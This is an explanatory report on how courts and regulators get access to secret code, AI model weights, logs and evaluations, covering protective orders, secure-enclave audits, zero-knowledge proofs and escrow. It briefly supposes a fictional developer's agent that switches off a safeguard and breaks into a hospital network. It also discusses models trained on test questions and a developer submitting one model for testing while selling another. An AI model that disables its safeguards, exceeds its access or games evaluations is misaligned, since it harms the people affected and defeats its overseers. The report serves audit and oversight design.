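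Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to Cybergenetics (2022). The company also reports that eight other methods used on the same data all pointed towards Chubbs, with estimates ranging from 10,000 to more than a quintillion. Their agreement makes a false match less likely, but the wide range shows how much the apparent strength of the evidence depends on choices built into each program.

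New Jersey's appeal judges reached the opposite conclusion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case that also relied on TrueAllele. They wrote that "hiding the source code is not the answer" and ordered its production under a protective order. They told trial judges to consider the reasons for the request, including expert evidence, as well as how specific it is, how well a protective order could protect the company, and anything unusual about the case.

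Corey Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, had written a 24-page declaration that listed the documents he needed and explained why he had to run the code as well as read it. He had already reviewed two similar programs. One of them, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, left some data out of its calculations without notifying its users. The validation studies didn't mention this, and the city stopped using the program.

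The judges were less impressed by TrueAllele's own studies, because Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed ones. Eighteen other courts had refused to order disclosure of the code, but they had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, on those studies and on each other's rulings.

The judges' reasoning was weaker where they cited errors in a competing program, STRmix, as a reason to inspect source code, because they acknowledged that testing had found those errors first. STRmix (2021) disputed the ruling's account of its software. The New York program is better evidence that reading the code can reveal something ordinary tests miss.

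Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, but any improper handling, even through negligence, would make the defence automatically liable for $1 million. The defence would also need $3 million of insurance. Perlin had estimated that reading the whole program at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He argued from this that access was pointless, but the judges took it as proof that handwritten notes were inadequate.

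The newest major ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, favoured Perlin. Judge Bove (2026) wrote it in March 2026 for the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The defence had been able to run TrueAllele on about 27,000 DNA profiles and had the algorithm and a log of code changes. Five other programs had given similar results. Bove concluded that the defence could test the program without its source code.

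Anderson's expert cited a software industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which would imply about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. Bove faulted the defence for not tying that average to TrueAllele, even though the defence's experts had seen the program's code in another case. In Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, TrueAllele's developer cites that earlier review as a sign of transparency.

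The federal decision doesn't overrule New Jersey's. Bove was deciding whether the evidence was reliable enough to use at trial, and he pointed out that defendants have other legal ways to obtain evidence. A defendant's access to TrueAllele's code may therefore depend on whether state or federal prosecutors bring the case.

### Google's search code and YouTube's viewers

Viacom, which owned television channels such as MTV, sued YouTube and its owner Google in 2007 for at least $1 billion over pirated clips. Viacom suspected that YouTube's search function steered people towards those clips, and demanded the function's source code, which also ran Google's main search engine. A Google engineer swore that nobody had designed the function to steer people towards pirated clips.

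In *The Football Association Premier League Limited et al v. Youtube, Inc*, Judge Stanton (2008) refused to order the disclosure of source code that had taken more than a thousand person-years to write "merely to allay speculation". Viacom had no evidence that an engineer's denial was false. He thought the existing protective order was careful, but "not as safe as nondisclosure". He also refused to order disclosure of the code for Video ID, YouTube's tool for finding copies of protected clips, because Viacom could study the tool by using it and reading technical documents about it.

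Stanton did order Google to hand over its viewing logs, which filled 12 terabytes. The logs recorded the video, the time, the viewer's username and their device's internet address for every view. Viacom needed to compare how often people watched pirated and lawful clips, and no other record could show this. Stanton dismissed concerns about viewers' privacy as speculative, partly because Google itself had said that an internet address alone usually can't identify someone.

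Princeton CITP's *Viacom, YouTube, and the Dangerous Assembly of Facts* called the ruling potentially troubling for privacy. JOLT Digest quoted a lawyer who summarized it as "trade secret wins; privacy loses". Google had defended its source code with sworn statements about the code's value, while the viewers had no lawyer in the case. Later that month, the companies agreed to replace usernames and internet addresses with codes that still let Viacom count the views.

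### What makes a need persuasive

Pickett succeeded because his expert could describe the tests he would run and point to a similar program in which reading the code had exposed a hidden fault. Viacom had only a theory about Google's code. Anderson's theory was detailed, but he had the program itself, which weakened his claim that he needed more.

Suppose a hospital is suing Larkfield, a fictional AI developer, and wants the source code for the safety controls on Larkfield's agent. A judge would probably refuse if the hospital's expert says only that nobody can trust an AI system without reading its code. The request would be much stronger if the expert produced logs showing that the agent switched off a safeguard before it entered the hospital's network, explained why further queries can't reveal the cause, and listed the files most likely to contain it.

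Larkfield could weaken the request by offering good access to the agent before the hearing. This gives developers a legal reason to offer useful access voluntarily, although a judge should check that the access is enough to answer the expert's question. In Anderson's case the defence could run thousands of tests, and a demonstration that Larkfield chose and ran itself would be a much poorer substitute.

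The test can also be circular, because an expert may need to see part of a secret to prove that the rest matters. Judges can reduce this problem by ordering disclosure in stages. Stanton made Google hand over the schema of one database, which shows how the data is organised but not the data itself. Larkfield might first have to produce a list of its safety tests, its bug reports and a log of changes to the agent. The hospital could then ask for particular files.

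### What a protective order says

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a template that companies litigating in Silicon Valley's federal courts can adapt. People who receive protected material under it may use that material only for the lawsuit and must keep it confidential even after the lawsuit ends. The New Jersey judges used the template as a benchmark when they rejected Cybergenetics' terms.

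The order's lowest tier, "confidential", lets the other side's employees see material if they need it for the case. "Attorneys' eyes only" generally limits access to outside lawyers, approved experts and the court, though the parties can agree to add certain in-house lawyers. An optional third tier, for source code, excludes those in-house lawyers too. A company can't put everything in the top tier, because the order prohibits "mass, indiscriminate" labelling. If someone challenges a label and the two sides can't agree, the company must defend the label in court within about three weeks or lose the protection.

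Before an expert sees material in the two upper tiers, the company receives the expert's CV and a list of everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the field over the past five years. The company has 14 days to object. If talks fail, the side that wants the expert must ask the judge to allow access. The company must then prove that the risk of sharing the material with the expert outweighs the need to do so, so it can't veto a critic simply because it dislikes the person.

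The order excludes experts who have worked for, or expect to work for, either side or its competitors. It can also bar anyone who sees the secrets from helping to obtain related patents until two years after the case ends. It has no general ban on working for a competitor later, but the parties can add restrictions on an expert's other work during the case.

Experts read source code in a review room, usually at the office of the company's lawyers, on a secure computer with no internet connection. The code must be searchable. The company may watch the experts only to make sure nobody copies anything, not to work out what they suspect.

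Experts can ask for paper copies of short passages of the code for reports and court filings, but they can't print the program to read it elsewhere. They must lock the copies away and may not scan them. The side reviewing the code must record who has inspected it, so that there is a list of people to question if it leaks.

Under the template order, anyone who discloses protected material by mistake must immediately tell the company, try to retrieve every copy, and ask the recipients to sign the order. The template sets no automatic fine, but a judge can punish a breach as contempt and set a lighter penalty for a misdirected email than for a theft.

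The rules have failed in the court that wrote the template. During Apple's patent dispute with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm failed to black out parts of an expert's report, which gave Samsung's employees access to the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. In 2014 a judge made the firm pay more than $2 million in costs. The leak was unintentional, but the employees couldn't forget the terms, and Samsung negotiated similar licences itself.

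### What experts found in Toyota's code

Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry sped up as she left an Oklahoma highway in September 2007. It crashed, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. After many similar reports, NASA engineers examined Toyota's electronic throttles for the US government, and in February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that explained the accidents.

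Lawyers for drivers suing Toyota later obtained the source code for experts to review. Michael Barr, a software engineer, and his colleagues spent about 18 months on the review, reading the code in a guarded room in Maryland with no internet connection. They also tested cars. Barr testified in Bookout's trial that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop a software task he called "Task X". The throttle could then stay open, and several safety checks could fail because the same task ran them. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory had protection against this kind of corruption.

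In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The company settled before the jury could consider further damages, and soon began talks to settle hundreds of other claims. Toyota denied that its software was defective and pointed out that nobody had shown the fault occurred in Bookout's car. The objection was fair, because such a fault could disappear when the engine restarted. Barr had proved that the failure was possible and explained how it would happen, much more than the drivers could have learned from outside the car.

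The review worked partly because the experts had time and could test their ideas on real cars. Barr could also explain the fault to a jury without revealing Toyota's name for the task, which he called "Task X". But his full report stayed confidential, so other engineers couldn't check all of his evidence.

### The data room in Facebook's case

In 2019, the European Commission investigated how Facebook used data and ran its Marketplace service. It first asked for categories of internal documents and received only a handful. It then demanded every document containing certain search terms. After months of negotiation, it cut the number of people whose files Facebook had to search from 58 to three, according to Alessi (2026), in *T-451/20*. Facebook, now Meta, still objected that the search would collect employees' private information.

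In its final demand, in May 2020, the Commission threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. Facebook sued in July and asked the court to suspend the demand, but supplied almost a million documents while it waited. In October the court's president suspended the demand until the Commission set up a separate procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to the business. The Commission had already proposed a virtual data room in May, and it formally adopted one in December.

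The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023) describes how the data room works. Meta sends the sensitive documents separately, and a few Commission investigators examine them with Meta's lawyers present. The lawyers can attend online, and Foo quotes the 2020 order as requiring equal numbers of lawyers and investigators. The two sides decide which documents belong in the case file, and a further procedure settles disagreements. Meta can remove names, but the Commission can demand the full version if its investigation needs it.

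The General Court upheld this arrangement in May 2023. It also rejected Meta's complaint that the search was too broad, and reviewed only the search terms Meta had specifically challenged. The Commission only had to show that it could reasonably suppose the documents might help. The company had to be specific about its objections, whereas in the American cases that burden fell on the person asking for the secret.

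In February 2026 an adviser to the higher court recommended dismissing Meta's appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). The recommendation isn't binding, but judges often follow such opinions, PYMNTS noted.

The data room protected employees' privacy rather than Meta's trade secrets, which Commission officials must already keep confidential. Its main advantage is that irrelevant private documents never enter the case file, but it also lets the company's lawyers see which documents interest the investigators.

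### Would these rules work for a frontier model?

A review room could hold a frontier developer's source code, as one did in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. A room like this is much less useful for a model's weights, because nobody can understand a model by reading a list of numbers. An expert has to run the model, change the inputs and perhaps alter its internal computations.

A single offline computer usually couldn't do this. Suppose Larkfield's model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. Just storing the weights would take two terabytes of memory, which means at least 11 specialised chips with 192 gigabytes each. Training the model further, to see whether it has abilities that its safeguards hide, would take several times as much memory. Few experts or courts own such equipment, so the tests would probably have to run on Larkfield's servers.

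The template would then need several changes.

| Clause in the template | Possible change for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| No experts who have ever worked for a competitor | Require a gap of a year or two, since many of the best evaluators have worked at AI companies |
| An offline computer | Reserve part of the developer's servers and guarantee a minimum amount of computing power |
| Limits on printing | Limit which test results leave the servers, and let the judge settle disputes |
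| The company may watch only to prevent copying | Keep records of the tests from the developer's lawyers and the team that trains the model |
| Retrieve every leaked copy | Never let the weights leave the developer's control |

The last change reflects the best argument for developers' caution. If a competitor obtained TrueAllele's code, Cybergenetics could sue for damages, and a judge could order the competitor to stop using it. If a criminal group or a hostile government copied a frontier model's weights, no court could get them back. The thief could train the model to ignore its safeguards and use it to attack computer networks. The public would bear much of that harm, so a developer can reasonably refuse terms that would be adequate for ordinary software.

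Each new place that holds the weights also gives attackers another target, and Larkfield might face several lawsuits and regulators at once. A law firm or university laboratory probably can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large developer can. Stanton's remark that a protective order is less safe than nondisclosure would be a stronger argument here than it was for Google's search code.

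But this argument applies mainly to copies of the weights. It doesn't justify withholding test results, incident reports or supervised access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Some test results could be dangerous, such as a model's instructions for making a weapon, but an order can restrict those results to people with suitable clearance. A secure enclave might eventually allow more private tests on the developer's machines.

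User logs raise a different problem because they contain the secrets of people outside the dispute. Removing names helps, as it did with YouTube's viewers, but chatbot conversations reveal far more about people than a list of videos does. A data room like the one in Facebook's case could keep irrelevant conversations out of the court file. Experts there would have to search a very large sample with software first and then read a small selection, because reading 20 million conversations at one minute each would take one person more than 160 working years.

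The users would also need someone to speak for them. Larkfield's lawyers might protect the users' privacy only when doing so helped Larkfield, and the hospital's lawyers would want as many conversations as possible. A judge could appoint an independent lawyer to check the search terms and remove conversations that neither side needs.

### Do companies overuse secrecy claims?

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts shouldn't recognise a trade secret privilege at all. Trade secret law exists to stop unfair competition, and a murder defendant who wants to examine DNA software isn't competing with the company that makes it. She thinks a protective order is enough to protect the company. In *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, Tashea uses the Chubbs ruling to make a similar argument. A bill in Congress would have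 ended the privilege for forensic software in federal criminal trials, but it hasn't become law.

In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019), law professor Sonia Katyal explains that companies relied more on trade secrecy to protect their code as software patents became harder to obtain. A patent eventually expires and requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, but a trade secret can last indefinitely. Katyal is concerned that, as public agencies use more private software, a rule that protects companies from competitors also prevents citizens from checking the decisions agencies make about them.

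Some of the record supports these critics. Cybergenetics wanted conditions far stricter than courts use for billion-dollar patent disputes, and Meta asked to hide evidence that the judge thought was merely embarrassing. Bove also noted that the source code of other DNA programs was readily accessible, so competition hasn't forced every maker to keep its code closed. Perlin had replied in the Chubbs case that free programs tend to be much shorter and less thoroughly tested, so openness may harm a company like his more.

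The critics' argument is weaker for frontier models than for DNA software. A thief could steal the weights from an honest expert, so Wexler's point that the person asking isn't a competitor doesn't answer the fear of theft. Her point works much better against a developer that labels its safety tests a trade secret. Those tests may reveal something about how the company trains its models, but a vetted expert can usually read them without creating a new danger to the public.

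Judges can also look at how a developer handles the material outside litigation. If Larkfield already gives its agent's logs to outside contractors under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it can't easily argue that showing them to a court-approved expert in a guarded room is too risky.

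## Can secure enclaves let an auditor test a model without holding a copy?

A secure enclave can let an auditor test a model without holding a copy if the test is a fixed set of questions and the model is small. In 2026 two outside evaluators tested a Google model inside an enclave, whose contents the machine's operator can't read. They did not receive the model's weights or give Google their questions. This weakens a developer's objection that an audit would expose its secrets. But an enclave can't make a developer take part, and the developers in the trials so far were all willing.

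### How an enclave works

A computer normally has to decrypt a file before using it, and whoever controls the machine can then read the contents from memory. An enclave's processor keeps the memory encrypted too, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that no software can read this key, not even the server owner's.

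Even with encrypted memory, the program inside the enclave could copy the data and send it out, so each side needs to know which program is running before sending anything. They can check this through a procedure called remote attestation. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, and the processor uses a key derived from them to sign a report on the software it has loaded. For each layer of software, the report gives a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a genuine chip signed the report.

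A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public, so anyone can rebuild the program and check that it produces the same fingerprint. But the manufacturer keeps the lowest layers of software, inside the processor, secret, so both sides have to trust Intel, AMD or whoever made the chip.

### A test with 1,000 hidden questions

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model from Larkfield, the fictional developer, helps people make dangerous chemicals. The regulator has 1,000 questions that it wants to reuse on other companies' models. Larkfield won't send its weights, and the regulator won't send its questions. With an enclave, the test could run like this:

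1. The two sides agree on the version of the model, the test program and who receives the results. Larkfield supplies a dummy model with the same controls, so the regulator can write its program without the real one.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. The request includes a random number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
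4. Larkfield sends its weights through an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read. The regulator sends its questions the same way, and each side approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the 1,000 answers to the regulator and shuts down.

Larkfield may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as addition or multiplication. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the regulator doesn't have to read the hidden code to know it can't leak the questions.

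| | Regulator | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | The model's answers and the visible parts of Larkfield's code | That the test ran, and the visible parts of the regulator's code |
| Doesn't learn | The weights | The questions and answers |
| Must trust | The chip's manufacturer, whoever can physically reach the machine, and Larkfield to load the right model | The chip's manufacturer, whoever can physically reach the machine, and its own review of the regulator's program |

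Larkfield's main worry would be a test program that hides pieces of the weights in its output. Limiting the size of the output greatly reduces this risk. A thousand answers of 500 words each take up about three megabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so even a malicious program could leak only a tiny fraction of the model.

### Why hide the tests from the developer?

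Most outside evaluators send questions to a model through the developer's interface and see only the answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls black-box access. The developer can see every question and has to promise not to record or train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that promises aren't enough and that an effective audit has to protect both sides' secrets.

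A developer can unintentionally spoil a test by training a model on its questions, since the model may then score well because of that exposure. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions to test OpenAI's o3 model, rather than their fully private set.

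Bucknall and colleagues also compare AI audits to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen knew the official emissions test procedure precisely enough to write software that recognised a test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the car ran. Hiding the questions from an AI developer would make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, although the model might still recognise from the questions that someone is testing it.

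Keeping the evaluators' methods secret from the developer can also make a test worse. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by telling evaluators more about the model, although the evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows. The argument for showing a company the test questions is much weaker when it is resisting a disclosure order, because the regulator can't count on its help.

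A neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the auditor's questions could do much of what an enclave does without special hardware. But the developer and the auditor would both have to trust the intermediary completely, and the weights could be stolen from one more place.

### The trials so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this kind of test, ran a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so none of the material was secret.

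Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on moving the files, running the test and returning the results. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours. It adds that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its data. The institute could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

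*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, a public model with eight billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The Amazon enclave it used had no graphics chip, the hardware that normally runs such models. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave multiplied it by another 2.2. Together they raised the price of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about 48-fold, from $0.12 to $5.80.

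They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the version run on a graphics chip, so the auditors weren't testing quite the same model. Newer hardware largely removes both problems for models of this size. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate that enclaves on its H100 chip slow the work by less than 5%.

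The 2026 trials were the first in which both sides risked exposing confidential material. Google DeepMind announced them on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, among other dangers. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

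OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. But this secrecy required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the data centre, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code for running the model was also proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement, but a regulator investigating a hostile company probably shouldn't.

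The trials also don't show that an enclave can hold a frontier model. Flash Lite ran on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Just storing a model with a trillion weights would take 25 such chips, and every connection between them would need protection. Trask and colleagues describe a secure cluster of this kind as their next milestone.

### Can mathematics replace trust in the chip?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it ran a particular model on a particular question without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from changing them later. It then runs the model, expresses the whole calculation as equations, and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that anyone can check such a proof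 in milliseconds to seconds, without trusting a chip manufacturer.

Producing the proof takes the most computation, but the amount needed has fallen quickly. The table compares four systems, each running on one graphics chip. The chips and methods differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Xia and colleagues give the figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives those for Solberg's own system and for Anthropic's FlashProve. The fourth system, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), is meant for auditors who choose the test inputs.

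| System | Weights in the model | Tokens per test | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 2.6 | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 | 3.9, for the operations it covers | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 | 111 | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to run it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same text. A company that answers millions of people a day could hardly prove every reply, but an audit has far fewer to prove. If each of the regulator's 1,000 questions, together with its answer, filled one of FlashProve's 1,024-token windows, one chip could prove them all in about two and a half hours. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents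 for 4,096 tokens, 1,000 requests of that length would cost $64.

The price is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a test of this size. A bigger problem is that these systems prove calculations in whole numbers, while developers normally serve their models with faster arithmetic that rounds differently. Sable's whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so the average result of an audit might change little. But a proof about the whole-number version doesn't show a regulator whether the original model gave a particular dangerous answer.

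Song's system checks random parts of the calculation the developer actually ran, rather than a substitute. By default, it is guaranteed to catch cheating only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are wrong. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. So far, Song has produced full proofs only for small models.

A proof also reveals the regulator's questions to the developer, because the developer has to run the model. This matters less in a single audit, since the developer has already committed to its weights and can't change them after reading the questions. But it could train its next model on them, so the regulator would need new questions each time. An enclave suits a regulator with a valuable set of questions, while a proof suits one that can easily write more and doesn't want to trust the hardware.

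### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker needs physical access to the server and can extract its secret keys, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Stolen attestation keys can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

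After TEE.fail, a cloud company with its own servers and a skilled technician may be able to break an enclave's guarantees without help from the chip's manufacturer. This undermines the assumption by Trask and colleagues that the two companies would have to collude. Someone with a stolen signing key could also forge a report that the agreed program was running in a protected machine when it wasn't.

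Who hosts the enclave therefore matters a great deal. If Larkfield hosts it, the weights never leave Larkfield's buildings, but its staff could physically attack the server to read the regulator's questions. If the regulator hosts it, the questions are safer and the weights are more exposed. Theft of the weights would be worse, because they can't be recalled, whereas the regulator can write new questions. It is probably better to keep the server at the developer's data centre and have an inspector watch it during the test. This would be inconvenient, but an attacker would have trouble attaching equipment to the server unnoticed.

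Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers would also make results harder to forge, since an attacker would have to break both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in either chip could expose the model's weights or the test questions.

### What an enclave test can miss

Enclaves work best when both sides can approve the whole test in advance. But evaluators find many dangerous behaviours by following up on a strange answer, changing the instructions and trying again. If each new version of the program took as long to write and approve as the one in the 2024 pilot, 20 rounds would take more than nine hours. The two sides could instead approve a program that generates follow-up questions automatically, but its tests would be limited to approaches its programmers had thought of.

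Changing the model, for example by training it further, is harder still. An enclave can in principle run the code for this if the developer approves the code and the machine has enough memory, but none of the three trials tried it. An enclave also can't replace the employee-level access that the European Commission may demand, because an auditor can't use it to interview engineers or notice worrying messages between colleagues.

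The most basic gap is that the developer chooses what to load into the enclave. Attestation can show that the tested weights have a certain fingerprint, but not that Larkfield's customers use the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could submit one version for testing and sell another.

Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the fingerprint with the audit result and serving customers from enclaves too, so that each customer can check that the audited model produced the reply. This would be a large change for most developers, but it has become plausible. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an AI service on Intel and Nvidia enclave hardware in Google's cloud, which Apple says can operate at global scale. Unreleased models would remain a problem because they have no customers to check them.

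### Could a court or regulator order one?

No court or regulator appears to have ordered an enclave test of an AI model. Google's trials were part of a voluntary partnership. NIST, the US government's standards institute, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations, but the results are meant to inform voluntary standards. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future AI laws could explicitly endorse such methods.

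Existing powers may be enough to require an enclave. The European Commission could specify one as the technical means of access when it demands access to a model. An American judge could require one instead of a review room in a protective order. The developer would then find it harder to argue that the order would expose its secrets, especially if the weights never leave its data centre.

An enclave could also protect the privacy of users' conversations, an issue that caused much of the delay in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. Google Cloud and MLCommons, the group behind AILuminate, already let hospitals test medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). A similar program could search chatbot logs and release only the number of matches. The count would be enough to measure how often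 a model repeats newspaper articles, but it wouldn't provide an example to show a jury.

An order would have to limit two powers that developers hold in the voluntary trials. In OpenMined's procedure, nothing runs until both sides approve the code, and the host can switch the enclave off. A reluctant developer could use either power to delay the test indefinitely. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers in voluntary evaluations can walk away if they dislike the terms. The order should set a deadline for objections to the code and name someone, such as a court-appointed expert, to settle them. It should also identify the exact model and make switching off the enclave without permission a breach.

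Developers might also welcome an enclave because access to the program can weaken a request for anything more, as in the federal TrueAllele case. Larkfield could offer an enclave test to avoid handing over its logs or internal test results. It could fairly argue that the test is enough if the regulator only wanted to know how the model answers certain questions. But the test wouldn't be enough to investigate why an agent broke into a hospital, since the model's answers to 1,000 questions can't show what the company knew beforehand.

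If Larkfield refuses to load the model, the regulator still needs a fine or a contempt finding. But the refusal would be easier to prove than most. OpenMined's 2024 pilot gave both sides a log of every action in the project, and a judge could use a similar log to check whether Larkfield had approved the code and supplied the weights by the deadline.

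## Does escrow or a condition of market access work better than punishment?

A condition of market access can work better than punishment if the company would lose more from being shut out than its customers would. In 2007 California used such a condition to get source code from voting machine makers within about three months, without fining anyone. Escrow has a more mixed record. It places the material with a third party before any dispute begins, but in Wisconsin two manufacturers argued for years about the terms, which kept reviewers from seeing code the companies had already deposited.

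### What a company deposits, and who can open it

Escrow usually protects customers in case a supplier goes bankrupt. A bank that depends on a small company's program might ask the company to leave its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the company stops maintaining the program. The cheapest way to check a deposit is to compare the files with a list. A better way is to build the program from the deposited code and compare it with the one the bank uses, since one missing file can make the rest useless. The customer often pays for this stricter check.

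The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems* requires anyone who sells voting machines to the state to deposit in escrow the source code, the finished program, the scripts that turn one into the other, the design documents and a list of the programmers. The company's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the machines in use and ensure that it continues to match. A wilful breach is a felony, and the State Board of Elections can add a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. Escrow therefore still needs punishment, because a company can make a false deposit or none at all.

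A companion statute, the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems*, lets the board, the state's technology department, the political party chairs and any county that buys the machines each send up to three reviewers, but none from a competitor. A county receives the code if the manufacturer goes bankrupt or fails to repair the software. The manufacturer must also post a bond of at least $10 million to cover damage from defects. A similar bond from an AI developer could cover fines for withholding material, so a regulator wouldn't have to collect the money in another country.

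North Carolina's procedure for reviews by outsiders took effect in 2024, more than 18 years after the escrow law. Staff of the state's Rules Review Commission had objected to an early version, partly because the election board had added searches of reviewers without consulting the public (*RRC Staff Opinion*, 2022). Reviewers get up to ten working days with offline computers and pay their own costs. They can analyse the code but can't test it, because the election board thought the words "review" and "examination" in the statute don't cover testing (Cox and Peaslee, *Request for Changes Pursuant to G.S. 150B-21.10*, 2024).

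### Why Diebold left North Carolina

North Carolina passed its escrow law in 2005 after losing more than 4,000 votes (Carlson, 2005, *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors*). In November Diebold, a large voting machine manufacturer, sued for an exemption. Its machines ran on Windows. According to a news report republished by VotersUnite, Diebold had no right to hand over Microsoft's code and couldn't name every programmer who had worked on it. The election board had told manufacturers to deposit what they could and explain what was missing, but this didn't reassure Diebold, which faced criminal penalties if a court read the law more strictly.

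A judge dismissed the case, but the board certified Diebold three days later anyway. EFF, a digital rights group that had opposed Diebold in court, then sued the board for certifying machines without reviewing all of their code, but lost. Diebold still had to make its deposit by 22 December, and it withdrew from the state instead. That left Election Systems & Software (ES&S) as the only approved manufacturer while counties were trying to buy new machines by the spring, according to Robertson (2005), in *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*.

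The law kept out machines that the state couldn't fully check, but the state didn't get Diebold's code, and ES&S had one fewer competitor there. Diebold may also have worried that other states would demand the same deposit if it complied. A frontier developer could similarly object that its systems contain software from chip makers and cloud companies. A law could let the developer identify the supplier and version of each outside component, and require the supplier to deposit the code only if it matters to safety.

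### How California got the code

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a review of the state's voting machines, in which teams led by University of California computer scientists would read the source code and try to break into working machines. *Frequently Asked Questions About Secretary of State Debra Bowen’s Top-To-Bottom Review* (2007) put the cost at about $262,000 per system, split equally between the manufacturer and the state. Many manufacturers had agreed, as a condition of certification, that the state could review their machines at any time and charge them for it. If one refused, Bowen could immediately start to withdraw its certification.

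Diebold, Sequoia and Hart InterCivic took part. Diebold had given up the North Carolina market rather than deposit its code, but it had more to lose in California, where counties already used its machines. The reviewers finished within two months and found serious security flaws. On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three companies' machines and restored it with restrictions, such as a limit of one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine per polling place. EFF reported that if a machine crashed, officials had to hand-check every vote cast on it.

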